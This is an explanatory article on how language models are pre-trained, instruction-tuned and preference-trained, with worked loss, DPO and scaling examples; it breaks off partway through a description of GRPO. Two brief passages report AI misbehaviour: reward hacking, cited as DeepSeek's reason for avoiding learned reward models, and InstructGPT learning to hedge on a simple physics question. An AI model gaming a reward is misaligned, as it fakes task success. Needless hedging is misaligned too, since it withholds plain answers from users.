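# Pre-training and instruction tuning of large language models, and how scaffolding changes their measured capabilities

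## What does a model learn from predicting the next token?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT, Gemini and most other systems that now write prose, answer questions and produce software run on such models. In pre-training, which uses most of the computing power, a training program feeds the model trillions of words of web pages, papers and program code and adjusts it until it predicts them well. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Post-training then makes it answer requests, usually beginning with supervised fine-tuning on examples of good responses. Testing a model also involves a prompt, a grading rule and often a set of software tools, each of which can change the score. Judging how much of a score comes from the model and how much from this setup requires knowing what the model learned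 in pre-training.

### Tokens, parameters and loss

A model reads text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The byte-pair encoding algorithm picks them by frequency, so a common word gets its own token and a rare one is split into several. Until recently, models miscounted the r's in "strawberry", which Barolo attributes to the fact that models received the word as a few chunks rather than ten letters.

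A model's parameters are the numbers, usually billions of them, that it uses to turn the tokens so far into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To adjust them, the training program takes a passage from the corpus and has the model assign probabilities at each position. The loss at each position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats the process with another passage. Nobody has to label the data, because the next token is already in the text, so the method can use a large part of the public web.

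Suppose the passage runs "The cat sat on the mat", and after the second "the" the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.6. The loss on that token is −ln 0.6 = 0.51. If the token after that gets a probability of only 0.05, its loss is 3.00, and the average over the two is 1.75. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, here about 5.8, which means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among 5.8 tokens. The perplexities of two models can be compared fairly only if both models split the same text into the same tokens.

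### How the loss falls with size and data

Loss falls smoothly enough as models grow that researchers can fit a formula to it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and described their final losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. For example, even a perfect predictor couldn't be certain which word follows "My favourite colour is". A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The constants A, B, α and β come from the fit.

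Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised in 2020 that most of any increase in computing budget should go into a bigger model. Hoffmann and colleagues later concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla on about the same computing budget as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (20 per parameter), and it did better than Gopher on a large range of tests.

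The conclusion has held up better than the constants in the formula. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) took 240 of the data points from a published figure and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which the Chinchilla team confirmed, and that rounding in the published exponents biased the predictions. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which did not match the model that Hoffmann and colleagues had built. The corrected formula, L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366, brings the ratio back to about 20.

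Even the figure of 20 tokens per parameter is uncertain. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds it stable under three ways of counting parameters. But *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), a refit with exponents fixed by theory, gives about 36, and *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identifies systematic biases in another of the original fitting methods. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, that ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use will often prefer a smaller model trained for much longer, because it costs less to run.

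The corrected formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Of each loss, 1.82 is E, which no model can eliminate. The difference of 0.03 is small, but the two models differ more clearly on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The usual benchmark score is the success rate, the share of tasks that the model gets right. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher.

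Success rates change very unevenly as loss falls. If an answer is ten tokens long and every token must be correct, a model with a probability of 0.6 per token produces the whole answer 0.6% of the time. Raising that probability to 0.9 increases the success rate to 35%, although the loss per token only falls from 0.51 to 0.11. A success rate can therefore stay near zero for much of training and then rise quickly. In *Olmo 3*, which documents a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report that their small trial models could score at chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. They therefore based early decisions on the loss on the correct answer, divided by its length in bytes.

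### Grammar, facts and some reasoning

A model learns grammar and geography because they improve its predictions, although the loss has no term for either. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned subject-verb agreement gives "are" a higher probability than "is", even though "cabinet" is the nearer noun. After "The capital of Australia is", a model that has learned the fact has a lower loss. After "Anna had 12 eggs, used 5 and dropped 2, which left her with", a model that does the subtraction predicts the next token better than one that guesses a plausible small number. The corpus contains far more such passages than the parameters can store individually, so training favours a general procedure where the model can learn one.

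That argument is about what training rewards, and it guarantees little about what a model learns, because a memorised phrase that predicts as well as a procedure gets the same loss. Barolo describes the models more cautiously, as mapping the statistical distribution of language in their training data, reproducing what is common there and becoming unreliable on what is rare.

A model still learns a good deal from pre-training. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, before any post-training, scores 75.3 on trivia questions from the quiz show Jeopardy, 80.6 on GSM8K (school-level arithmetic word problems) and 43.8 on the harder competition problems of MATH. The arithmetic seems to come much less from ordinary web text than the trivia does, likely in part because people publish their results more often than the steps behind them. In short trial runs, Ettinger and colleagues continued training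 a model on 5 billion tokens. With web pages alone, it scored 18.4 on GSM8K and 7.9 on the programming benchmark HumanEval. When they mixed in synthetic examples of worked reasoning, those scores rose to 26.8 and 19.5, while MMLU fell from 55.2 to 53.7.

### How a base model behaves

A base model may have learned the answer to a question and still not give it. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with the same question about Germany. This is a sound prediction because a bare question on the web is often part of a quiz or worksheet, where another question follows. To get "Paris", the user has to make it the likely continuation, for instance by writing "The capital of France is".

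GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, popularized a more general version of this trick, called few-shot prompting. The user puts a few solved examples before the unsolved one, as in "Spain: Madrid. Italy: Rome. France:". The examples don't change the model's parameters. They only establish that this is the kind of document in which the name of a city comes next. A prompt without examples is called zero-shot. Base models still need this kind of framing. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the default persona of chat models, examined how base models describe themselves by giving them the opening of a self-description to finish.

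*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several base models on 500 mathematics questions with no added text. Another model judged whether each response tried to answer the question or merely continued the text. DeepSeek-V3-Base tried to answer least often, but did so more often when the question was placed in a written conversation between a user and an assistant. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models tried to answer every question without this conversation format.

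The prompt format also changed the scores a great deal. With the same parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 23.8 across five mathematics benchmarks when the prompt included four solved examples, 38.2 with the bare question, and 0.0 in the conversation format that DeepSeek had used for its own model. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pre-trained the model on questions joined to their answers, which would have made the bare question a familiar format. This remains a hypothesis, but Alibaba did use question-and-answer data from chat models in pre-training. If it is right, a base model that answers questions readily has already had some of its instruction tuning during pre-training.

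### Today's corpora and mid-training

For most models, nobody outside the company can check such a suspicion. Olmo 3 is an exception because the Allen Institute released the data for every stage. Pre-training used over 90% of the computing power, and the 32-billion-parameter model was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, roughly 170 per parameter.

The corpus is a heavily filtered and reweighted selection of web text. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for spam, language and repetitive text left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A classifier then graded the pages for quality, and its examples of good text came largely from collections of instructions and chats. Benchmarks influenced even this pre-training text, because the team used them to set the proportions of topics. They trained many tiny models on different blends and chose the blend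 with the lowest predicted loss on benchmark answers. That blend has a much larger share of science and software than the web does.

The next stage, mid-training, is shorter. The model still predicts the next token, but on very different text that is selected and largely synthetic.

| Kind of text in Olmo 3 | Pre-training mix (5.93 trillion tokens) | Mid-training mix (100 billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
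| Web pages | 76.1% | 27.5% |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Program code | 6.9% | 20.0% |
| Mathematics, including arXiv papers | 3.4% | 19.2% |
| Question-and-answer sets | none added | 13.9% |
| Worked reasoning ("thinking traces") | none added | 8.3% |
| Instructions with responses | none added | 6.1% |

Ettinger and colleagues included the instructions and thinking traces to prepare the model for post-training. To test their effect on the base model, they compared versions of the mix with and without them, at the same total length. With them, the average base-model score rose from 48.8 to 50.7 and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. The 5.6-point gain in mathematics is less likely to be noise than some of the smaller gains, since two mid-training runs of the 32-billion-parameter model that differed only in their random seed ended 1.3 points apart on mathematics.

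Olmo 3 is not unusual in this. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that reuses Olmo 3's mid-training mix almost unchanged. Coding models go much further. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-5, Kimi-Dev and Composer 2 all had a mid-training stage of hundreds of billions of tokens, made up of long documents and records of models working with tools.

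The term "base model" is now ambiguous because papers disagree on whether it includes mid-training, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes has no standard definition. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate base models, counts mid-training as part of pre-training, so a base model has already been through it, while *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* treats it as something added on top of a base model. In the more common usage, a base model in 2026 is one that has not had the official post-training, but it may well have been trained on billions of tokens of instructions and worked solutions. If so, comparing it with its tuned successor will understate what such data contributed, since part of the effect is already in the base score. Base scores from different developers also can't be compared cleanly unless both have published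 their mid-training mix.

A small formatting change in the training data can greatly affect such a score, as the Olmo 3 trials show. Chat models use special tokens to mark where a speaker's turn begins and ends. When Ettinger and colleagues left these tokens in the instruction data for mid-training, the resulting base model wrote them into its answers, and its GSM8K score dropped from 49.43 to 0. With the same chat layout in ordinary characters, it scored 46.02. The model could probably still do the arithmetic in both cases, since Ettinger and colleagues attribute the drop to 0 mainly to the grading program, which could no longer find the answers.

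## How is a pre-trained model taught to follow instructions?

A base model answers a question only when an answer is a likely continuation of the prompt. Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, is further training on pairs of instructions and good responses, which makes an answer the likely continuation of almost any request. The model still learns by predicting the next token, and only the training text and the rule for which tokens count towards the loss are different.

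### One example, step by step

A training example might pair the instruction "Translate into French: The dog runs." with the response "Le chien court." A program first puts both into a chat template, a fixed layout with special tokens for each turn. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) used a simple template to train the Tülu family of open models in *How Far Can Camels Go?* In that template, one marker opens the user's turn, another opens the assistant's turn, and a third ends the response. The model receives the instruction, response and markers as a single sequence of tokens.

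The model then assigns a probability to each token, and a mask removes everything except the response from the loss. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Part of the sequence | Counts towards the loss? | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| User marker, instruction and assistant marker | No | – | – |
| "Le" | Yes | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| "chien" | Yes | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| "court" | Yes | 0.4 | 0.92 |
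| "." | Yes | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| End marker | Yes | 0.7 | 0.36 |

The loss for this example is the average of the last five rows, 0.46. Written out, it is

L = −Σ m_j ln p(t_j | t_1, …, t_{j−1}) / Σ m_j

where t_j is the token at position j, and m_j is 1 for tokens of the response and 0 for all others. Setting every m_j to 1 gives back the pre-training loss.

The masked tokens still matter, because the model reads them before it predicts the response. When it predicts "chien", it also reads the example's "Le", even if it would have written something else there. Counting the end marker teaches the model to stop. In a longer conversation, every assistant turn counts and every user turn is masked. If the model also used a search engine or another tool, the mask has to cover the tool's output. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that otherwise the model learns to predict search results as if it had chosen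 them.

When someone later types a request, the software puts it into the same template and adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A response always followed that marker in the training data, so the model predicts a response.

The usual argument for masking the prompt is that a model has to write responses, not questions, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats loss on the prompt as wasted signal. The evidence for this common practice is thinner than one might expect. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) gave prompt and response tokens separate weights between 0 and 1. They trained 525 models, covering 35 weightings for each of 15 combinations of base model and dataset. The standard setting (0 for the prompt, 1 for the response) never had the best average score.

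The best weighting beat the standard one by an average of 6.55% in relative terms. A developer should expect a smaller gain, because Chatterjee and colleagues picked the best of 35 weightings using the same benchmarks on which they measured the gain. Even with this selection, the gain was below 5% in nine of the 15 combinations. Counting the prompt in full was the best choice in only one combination. Masking the prompt therefore seems a decent default, though probably not the best option.

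### FLAN and its successor

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) described FLAN, a Google model that was one of the first large tests of instruction tuning. They started with a 137-billion-parameter base model and collected 62 existing research datasets for tasks such as translation, sentiment classification and reading comprehension. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that turned its entries into instructions. Some templates reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review with a given sentiment.

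Wei and colleagues tested whether the model would follow instructions for types of task it had not been tuned on. They sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and, to test a model on one cluster, tuned it only on the others. A model tested on translation had therefore been tuned on no translation examples, although its pre-training data included text in several languages.

With the best template for each dataset, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had examples in its prompt. Comparing FLAN with its own base model shows the effect of tuning more clearly. Tuning raised the zero-shot score on French-to-English translation from 7.2 to 35.5 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, and the score on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA from 18.4 to 55.0. The base model reached 34.7 and 55.1 on these tests when its prompt contained a few solved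 examples, so tuning improved the scores about as much as adding examples did. On the first part of ANLI, where a model judges whether one statement follows from another, tuning raised the zero-shot score from 39.6 to 47.7, while the base model scored only 39.0 with examples.

Instruction tuning helped much less on tests that already involved continuing text. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, most of them sentence completions. The base model was also at a disadvantage throughout, because Wei and colleagues gave it prompts that OpenAI had optimised for GPT-3, without adapting them.

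The instructions themselves accounted for much of the gain. When Wei and colleagues tuned the model on bare inputs and outputs, it averaged 37.3 on four held-out clusters, compared with 55.2 when they tuned it with instructions. Part of that gap may come from a mismatch between training and testing, since the test prompts still contained instructions. They removed the mismatch by putting only the dataset's name before each input in both tuning and testing, and the model averaged 47.0. Using more datasets per cluster also helped, but writing more templates per dataset made almost no difference.

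Hyung Won Chung and colleagues at Google scaled up instruction tuning in 2022. According to Wei and Tay's *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* (2022), the largest model was the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, and the training set covered more than 1,800 tasks. The training set mixed prompts with and without solved examples and included some step-by-step reasoning. The tuned model, Flan-PaLM, scored 75.2% on MMLU with five examples in the prompt. According to The Decoder's *Fine-tuning with instructions*, most of the improvement came with the first 282 tasks, and increasing the number to 1,836 added little.

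Both projects used little compute compared with pre-training. FLAN was tuned for 30,000 steps, less than 2% of the number used in pre-training. The steps were small, at 8,192 tokens each, so tuning processed about 246 million tokens, while the pre-training corpus had 2.49 trillion. Wei and Tay estimate that tuning PaLM took 0.2% as much compute as pre-training it.

The two projects got different results for small models. In the FLAN experiments, tuning raised scores on held-out tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered them for models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning some 40 tasks had used up the small models' capacity. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tuned five sizes of Google's T5, starting at 80 million parameters, on up to 1,836 tasks and found gains at every size. On held-out tasks, only the smallest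 model stopped improving before all the tasks had been added. Capacity may still matter somewhat, because scores on tasks in the training set peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, less so in larger models. The base models and the data both differed from FLAN's, so the cause of the different results is unclear, but FLAN's result does not hold for small models in general.

Longpre and colleagues also showed that tuning can fit a model closely to a particular style of test. When they removed prompts containing solved examples from the training data of a 3-billion-parameter T5, its zero-shot MMLU score fell from 50.3 to 47.3, but its score with examples in the prompt fell from 52.4 to 38.7. Testing only with examples in the prompt would have greatly overstated how much ability the model had lost.

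### Where the examples come from

Rewriting academic datasets takes little work, but the answers tend to be very short, often a single word or label. Developers therefore also use demonstrations that people write from scratch, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT in 2022, and answers generated by a stronger model. They also use chatbot conversations that users have shared online.

Wang and colleagues compared such sources by tuning the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on each of 12 datasets. The table gives some of the results. The last column is the share of open-ended requests on which GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's answer to one from Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

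| Tuning data | Source | Mean response (tokens) | MMLU | GSM8K | Preferred by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | – |
| SuperNI | Academic datasets | 39 | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.2% |
| Flan V2 | Academic datasets | 31 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 3.2% |
| CoT | Academic datasets with written-out reasoning | 53 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 6.0% |
| Dolly | People | 91 | 45.6 | 18.0 | 13.7% |
| Open Assistant 1 | People | 213 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 58.1% |
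| Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 65 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 21.9% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | Davinci-003 and GPT-4 | 162 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 63.1% |
| ShareGPT | Shared conversations | 358 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 70.5% |
| Mixture of seven datasets | People and models | – | 49.3 | 40.5 | 56.5% |

No dataset was best at everything. SuperNI raised the MMLU score by 7 points but lowered GSM8K to 4.0, probably because its short answers taught the model to skip the working that arithmetic problems need. The mixture had the best average. The highest values in the last column belong to the datasets with the longest responses. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4's preference for a model rose with the number of different tokens the model produced, so that column partly measures length and variety rather than usefulness.

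The base model mattered at least as much as the data. Wang and colleagues also tuned four base models of about 7 billion parameters on the same mixture. The models' average scores ranged from 22.2 for OPT to 45.7 for LLaMA-2, which was pre-trained on about ten times as many tokens.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, which takes a great deal of memory for a large model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper method that many of the experiments below use. It freezes each original matrix of parameters, W₀, and learns a correction to it:

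W = W₀ + (α/r) B A

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Their shared inner dimension, r, is called the rank, and α sets the size of the correction. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With r = 16, B and A together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. After training, a developer can add the correction to W₀, and the tuned model then takes no more computation to run than the original. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a version of GPT-3 that performed comparably on two tests when tuned with 37.7 million trainable parameters instead of 175 billion.

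That may overstate LoRA's performance a little. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews more careful comparisons, with 10 to 20 random seeds per method, in which LoRA trails full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. In instruction tuning of Llama-2-7B, LoRA fell short at ranks of 16 and 64 but closed the gap at a rank of 256. LoRA's restriction tends to make the model learn less from the new data but also forget less of what it knew, as *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes.

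### Quality, quantity and noise

Extra examples stop helping quite early. The LIMA project made this point in 2023 by tuning a model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to extract information from texts and got most of the improvement from a quarter of the training data.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Aware Data Selection in Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models*, compared tuning on a full dataset with tuning on a tenth of it. LLaMA-2-7B averaged 36.03 across nine benchmarks when tuned on all 52,002 examples of GPT4-Alpaca. With a random tenth it averaged 35.69, so the other nine-tenths added about a third of a point. With a tenth that the researchers selected, it averaged 37.20. To select those examples, they ran sample problems through the model and recorded how its activations, the intermediate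 values inside the network, shifted between the first token and the last. They then kept the training examples whose activations pointed most strongly in the same direction.

The gain over the full set is small. The method also partly chose data to suit the tests, because its sample problems came from separate portions of the same benchmarks used for the final scores. A subset selected using ChatGPT's ratings did worse, scoring 35.18, below the randomly chosen subset.

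"Quality" is also a vague term. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, tested four simple measures of it in 48 training runs with two base models. For each measure, they divided the data into low, middle and high groups with equal numbers of tokens. The ratio of response length to prompt length was the best predictor of low loss on new examples, better than a measure of how closely the response matched the prompt in meaning.

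The loss mask probably explains much of this. Prompts don't count towards the loss, so a group consisting mostly of prompts contains less training signal than a group with the same number of tokens but fewer prompts. Some of the apparent effect of data quality was therefore an effect of the amount of training signal. The result is also tentative, since each run used one random seed and a tenth of the data, and the groups barely differed when another model judged the answers.

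Careful data selection can also lower a model's score. *IKS-Instruct* (2026) reports that enlarging a dataset about Indian knowledge systems from 13,882 to 20,000 pairs lowered the tuned model's score from 6.39 to 6.33. Most of the added pairs were automatically generated mathematics with many errors. A later, cleaned version with 7,130 pairs did better on several measures of data quality, but the model tuned on it scored only 6.12.

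Errors in the instructions seem to do less harm than errors in the answers. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) damaged the instructions in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of 122,806 examples. They deleted, shuffled, replaced or inserted words, removed words such as "the" and "of", or added spelling mistakes, and left the responses intact. Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.8 on MMLU after tuning on clean instructions and 66.0 after tuning on only damaged ones. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 74.3 in both cases. This is partly expected under the usual loss mask, because the model is never trained to write the damaged text.

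Training on damaged instructions also worked better than training on clean ones in one case where the test instructions were damaged. On Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, the untuned Qwen model scored 54.9 with every test instruction damaged. Tuning on clean instructions made the model more dependent on tidy wording and lowered its score to 50.6, while tuning on damaged ones lowered it only to 53.8.

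The MMLU result is weaker evidence that wording doesn't matter in training. The two models had already scored 65.8 and 74.3 on that test before tuning, with five solved examples in the prompt, so there was no gain from tuning for bad instructions to undo. Any harm would be more likely to show up in a zero-shot test on unfamiliar tasks, like the one on which FLAN's average was 18 points lower when it was trained without instructions.

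## What do preference training and reinforcement learning add?

Instruction tuning trains a model to imitate chosen responses. The loss on each token depends only on the probability the model gives it, so getting a crucial figure wrong may add no more to the loss than missing a synonym. Someone also has to supply the good responses. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) points out that people find it much easier to pick the best of several responses than to write one. In rejection sampling, the simplest way to use this fact, the model writes several responses to each prompt, a person or program keeps the best, and the developer uses those for more instruction tuning. Preference training also uses the rejected responses.

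### From comparisons to rewards

In the basic set-up, a labeller reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. A reward model turns many such choices into a score for any response. It is usually a copy of the instruction-tuned model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number, r, instead of a probability for every token. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual link between rewards and choices, the Bradley-Terry model:

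P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. The labeller should choose A 50% of the time if A and B have equal rewards, 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3.

The loss for one comparison is −ln σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the reward for the response that won and r_l the reward for the one that lost. If the reward model gives the winner 0.2 and the loser 1.2, it assigns a 27% probability to the labeller's choice, and the loss is 1.31. Training raises the winner's reward and lowers the loser's. Adding 5 to both rewards would leave the loss unchanged, because it depends only on the difference between them. A reward of 2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another reward.

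### Reward with a penalty for drifting

The obvious next step would be to train the language model to get the highest reward it can. The trouble is that the reward model learned from responses that the starting model wrote, and its scores become unreliable on text that looks very different. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, and maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this formula, x is a prompt, y is a response, π is the model in training and π_ref is the starting model, usually the instruction-tuned one. The first term is the average reward of the responses that π generates. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those responses. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as π becomes more different from π_ref. β sets how strongly this difference is penalized.

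Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The starting model gives A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. The reward is 0 for A and 1 for B, and β is 0.5.

| Model | P(A) | P(B) | Average reward | Divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Best compromise | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Always answers B | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.40 |

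The best compromise has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the results add up to 1. The multiplication gives 0.7 × e⁰ = 0.70 for A and 0.3 × e² = 2.22 for B. Dividing both by their sum, 2.92, gives 0.24 and 0.76. Raising β to 2 strengthens the penalty, so B only reaches 0.41, while lowering β to 0.1 brings B to 0.9999.

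The formula also implies that an answer the starting model would almost never give can become common only if its reward is very large. This is one source of the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds ability.

Nobody can apply the formula directly to a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ responses of just ten tokens. Reinforcement learning instead approaches the optimum by trial and error. The model writes some responses, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes those that scored better than expected more likely. The standard algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which needs another large network, the value model, to estimate the expected reward.

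### DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the reward model and the trial-and-error stage. They solved the formula above for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

Any model is therefore the optimum for some reward function, and its probabilities determine that function apart from the term with Z(x). That term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in Bradley-Terry, which uses only the difference between two rewards. In the example, 0.5 × ln(0.76/0.30) is 0.46 for B and 0.5 × ln(0.24/0.70) is −0.54 for A. The difference is 1, the same as the gap between the original rewards.

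Putting this difference into the reward model's loss gives direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

L = −ln σ( β ln(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β ln(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

The training program needs only the probabilities that the new model and the starting model assign to the winning and losing responses. At first the models are identical, so their probabilities are the same and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Each update makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order have more influence on the update. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

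In the DPO paper's tests, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue. Despite their mathematical equivalence, the two methods can behave differently in practice, because DPO learns from a fixed set of responses while PPO uses scores for new responses the model writes during training. The DPO loss can also fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, provided the rejected one's probability drops faster. If labellers always choose B over A, raising B's probability relative to A's always lowers the loss further, so in practice the learning rate and the length of training also help determine how far the model moves.

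### InstructGPT, the first large demonstration

OpenAI used the older method, with a separate reward model, to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors and took most of the prompts from customers trying out earlier versions of the models (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

The team began with instruction tuning on about 13,000 prompts, for which the contractors wrote responses. The loss on new examples started rising after one pass through this data, but the team made 16 passes because people preferred the resulting models.

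To provide training data for the reward model, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking was an efficient way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. Language models of all three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters) were trained with a 6-billion-parameter reward model.

PPO then trained the language models on another 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's scores and a penalty for divergence. For the largest model, this stage took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3.

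The contractors preferred responses from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT in 85% of comparisons. Part of that lead came from how GPT-3 was prompted. When the team gave GPT-3 a few solved examples before each request, InstructGPT's win rate dropped to 71%. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour competing to find the best set of examples.

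The result for the small model reflects people's preferences and doesn't mean that it had more knowledge or skill. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, it did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, though the larger InstructGPT models improved. In tasks such as summarising a supplied text, the InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

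The team also tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN collection of academic datasets. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to that version in 78% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues suggest this was because such collections consist mostly of classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customer requests. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

A reward model's consistency is limited by that of the people whose preferences it learns. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on four-fifths of the contractors predicted those contractors' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining fifth's with 69.6%. A separate group of labellers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the contractors did, so the preferences weren't peculiar to the original contractors, although everyone in both groups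 worked under instructions that OpenAI had written.

Those instructions probably made InstructGPT more likely to hedge. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed possible outcomes. The team suspected that contractors had been rewarding caution, as instructed, and that the reward model had learned to favour hedging. The training also made the model more obedient, which did not always make it more polite. Compared with GPT-3, it wrote less toxic text when told to be respectful, about as much when given no instruction about tone, and much more when told to be toxic.

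PPO also lowered InstructGPT's scores on the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, a loss of performance that comes with making a model behave as people want. They reduced it by mixing ordinary next-token prediction on pre-training text into the PPO updates. This recovered most of the lost performance and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but the model still scored below GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation. A heavier divergence penalty worked less well because it lowered reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores.

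### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check whether a response is correct. It can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code on test cases. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses such a check in place of the reward model.

The Chinese company DeepSeek applied this on a large scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with DeepSeek-V3-Base and skipped instruction tuning. It used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between markers. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the markers. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had found that long training with them encourages reward hacking, in which a model finds responses that score well without being good.

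The training algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the model writes a group of responses, 16 in this case. Each response i then gets an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

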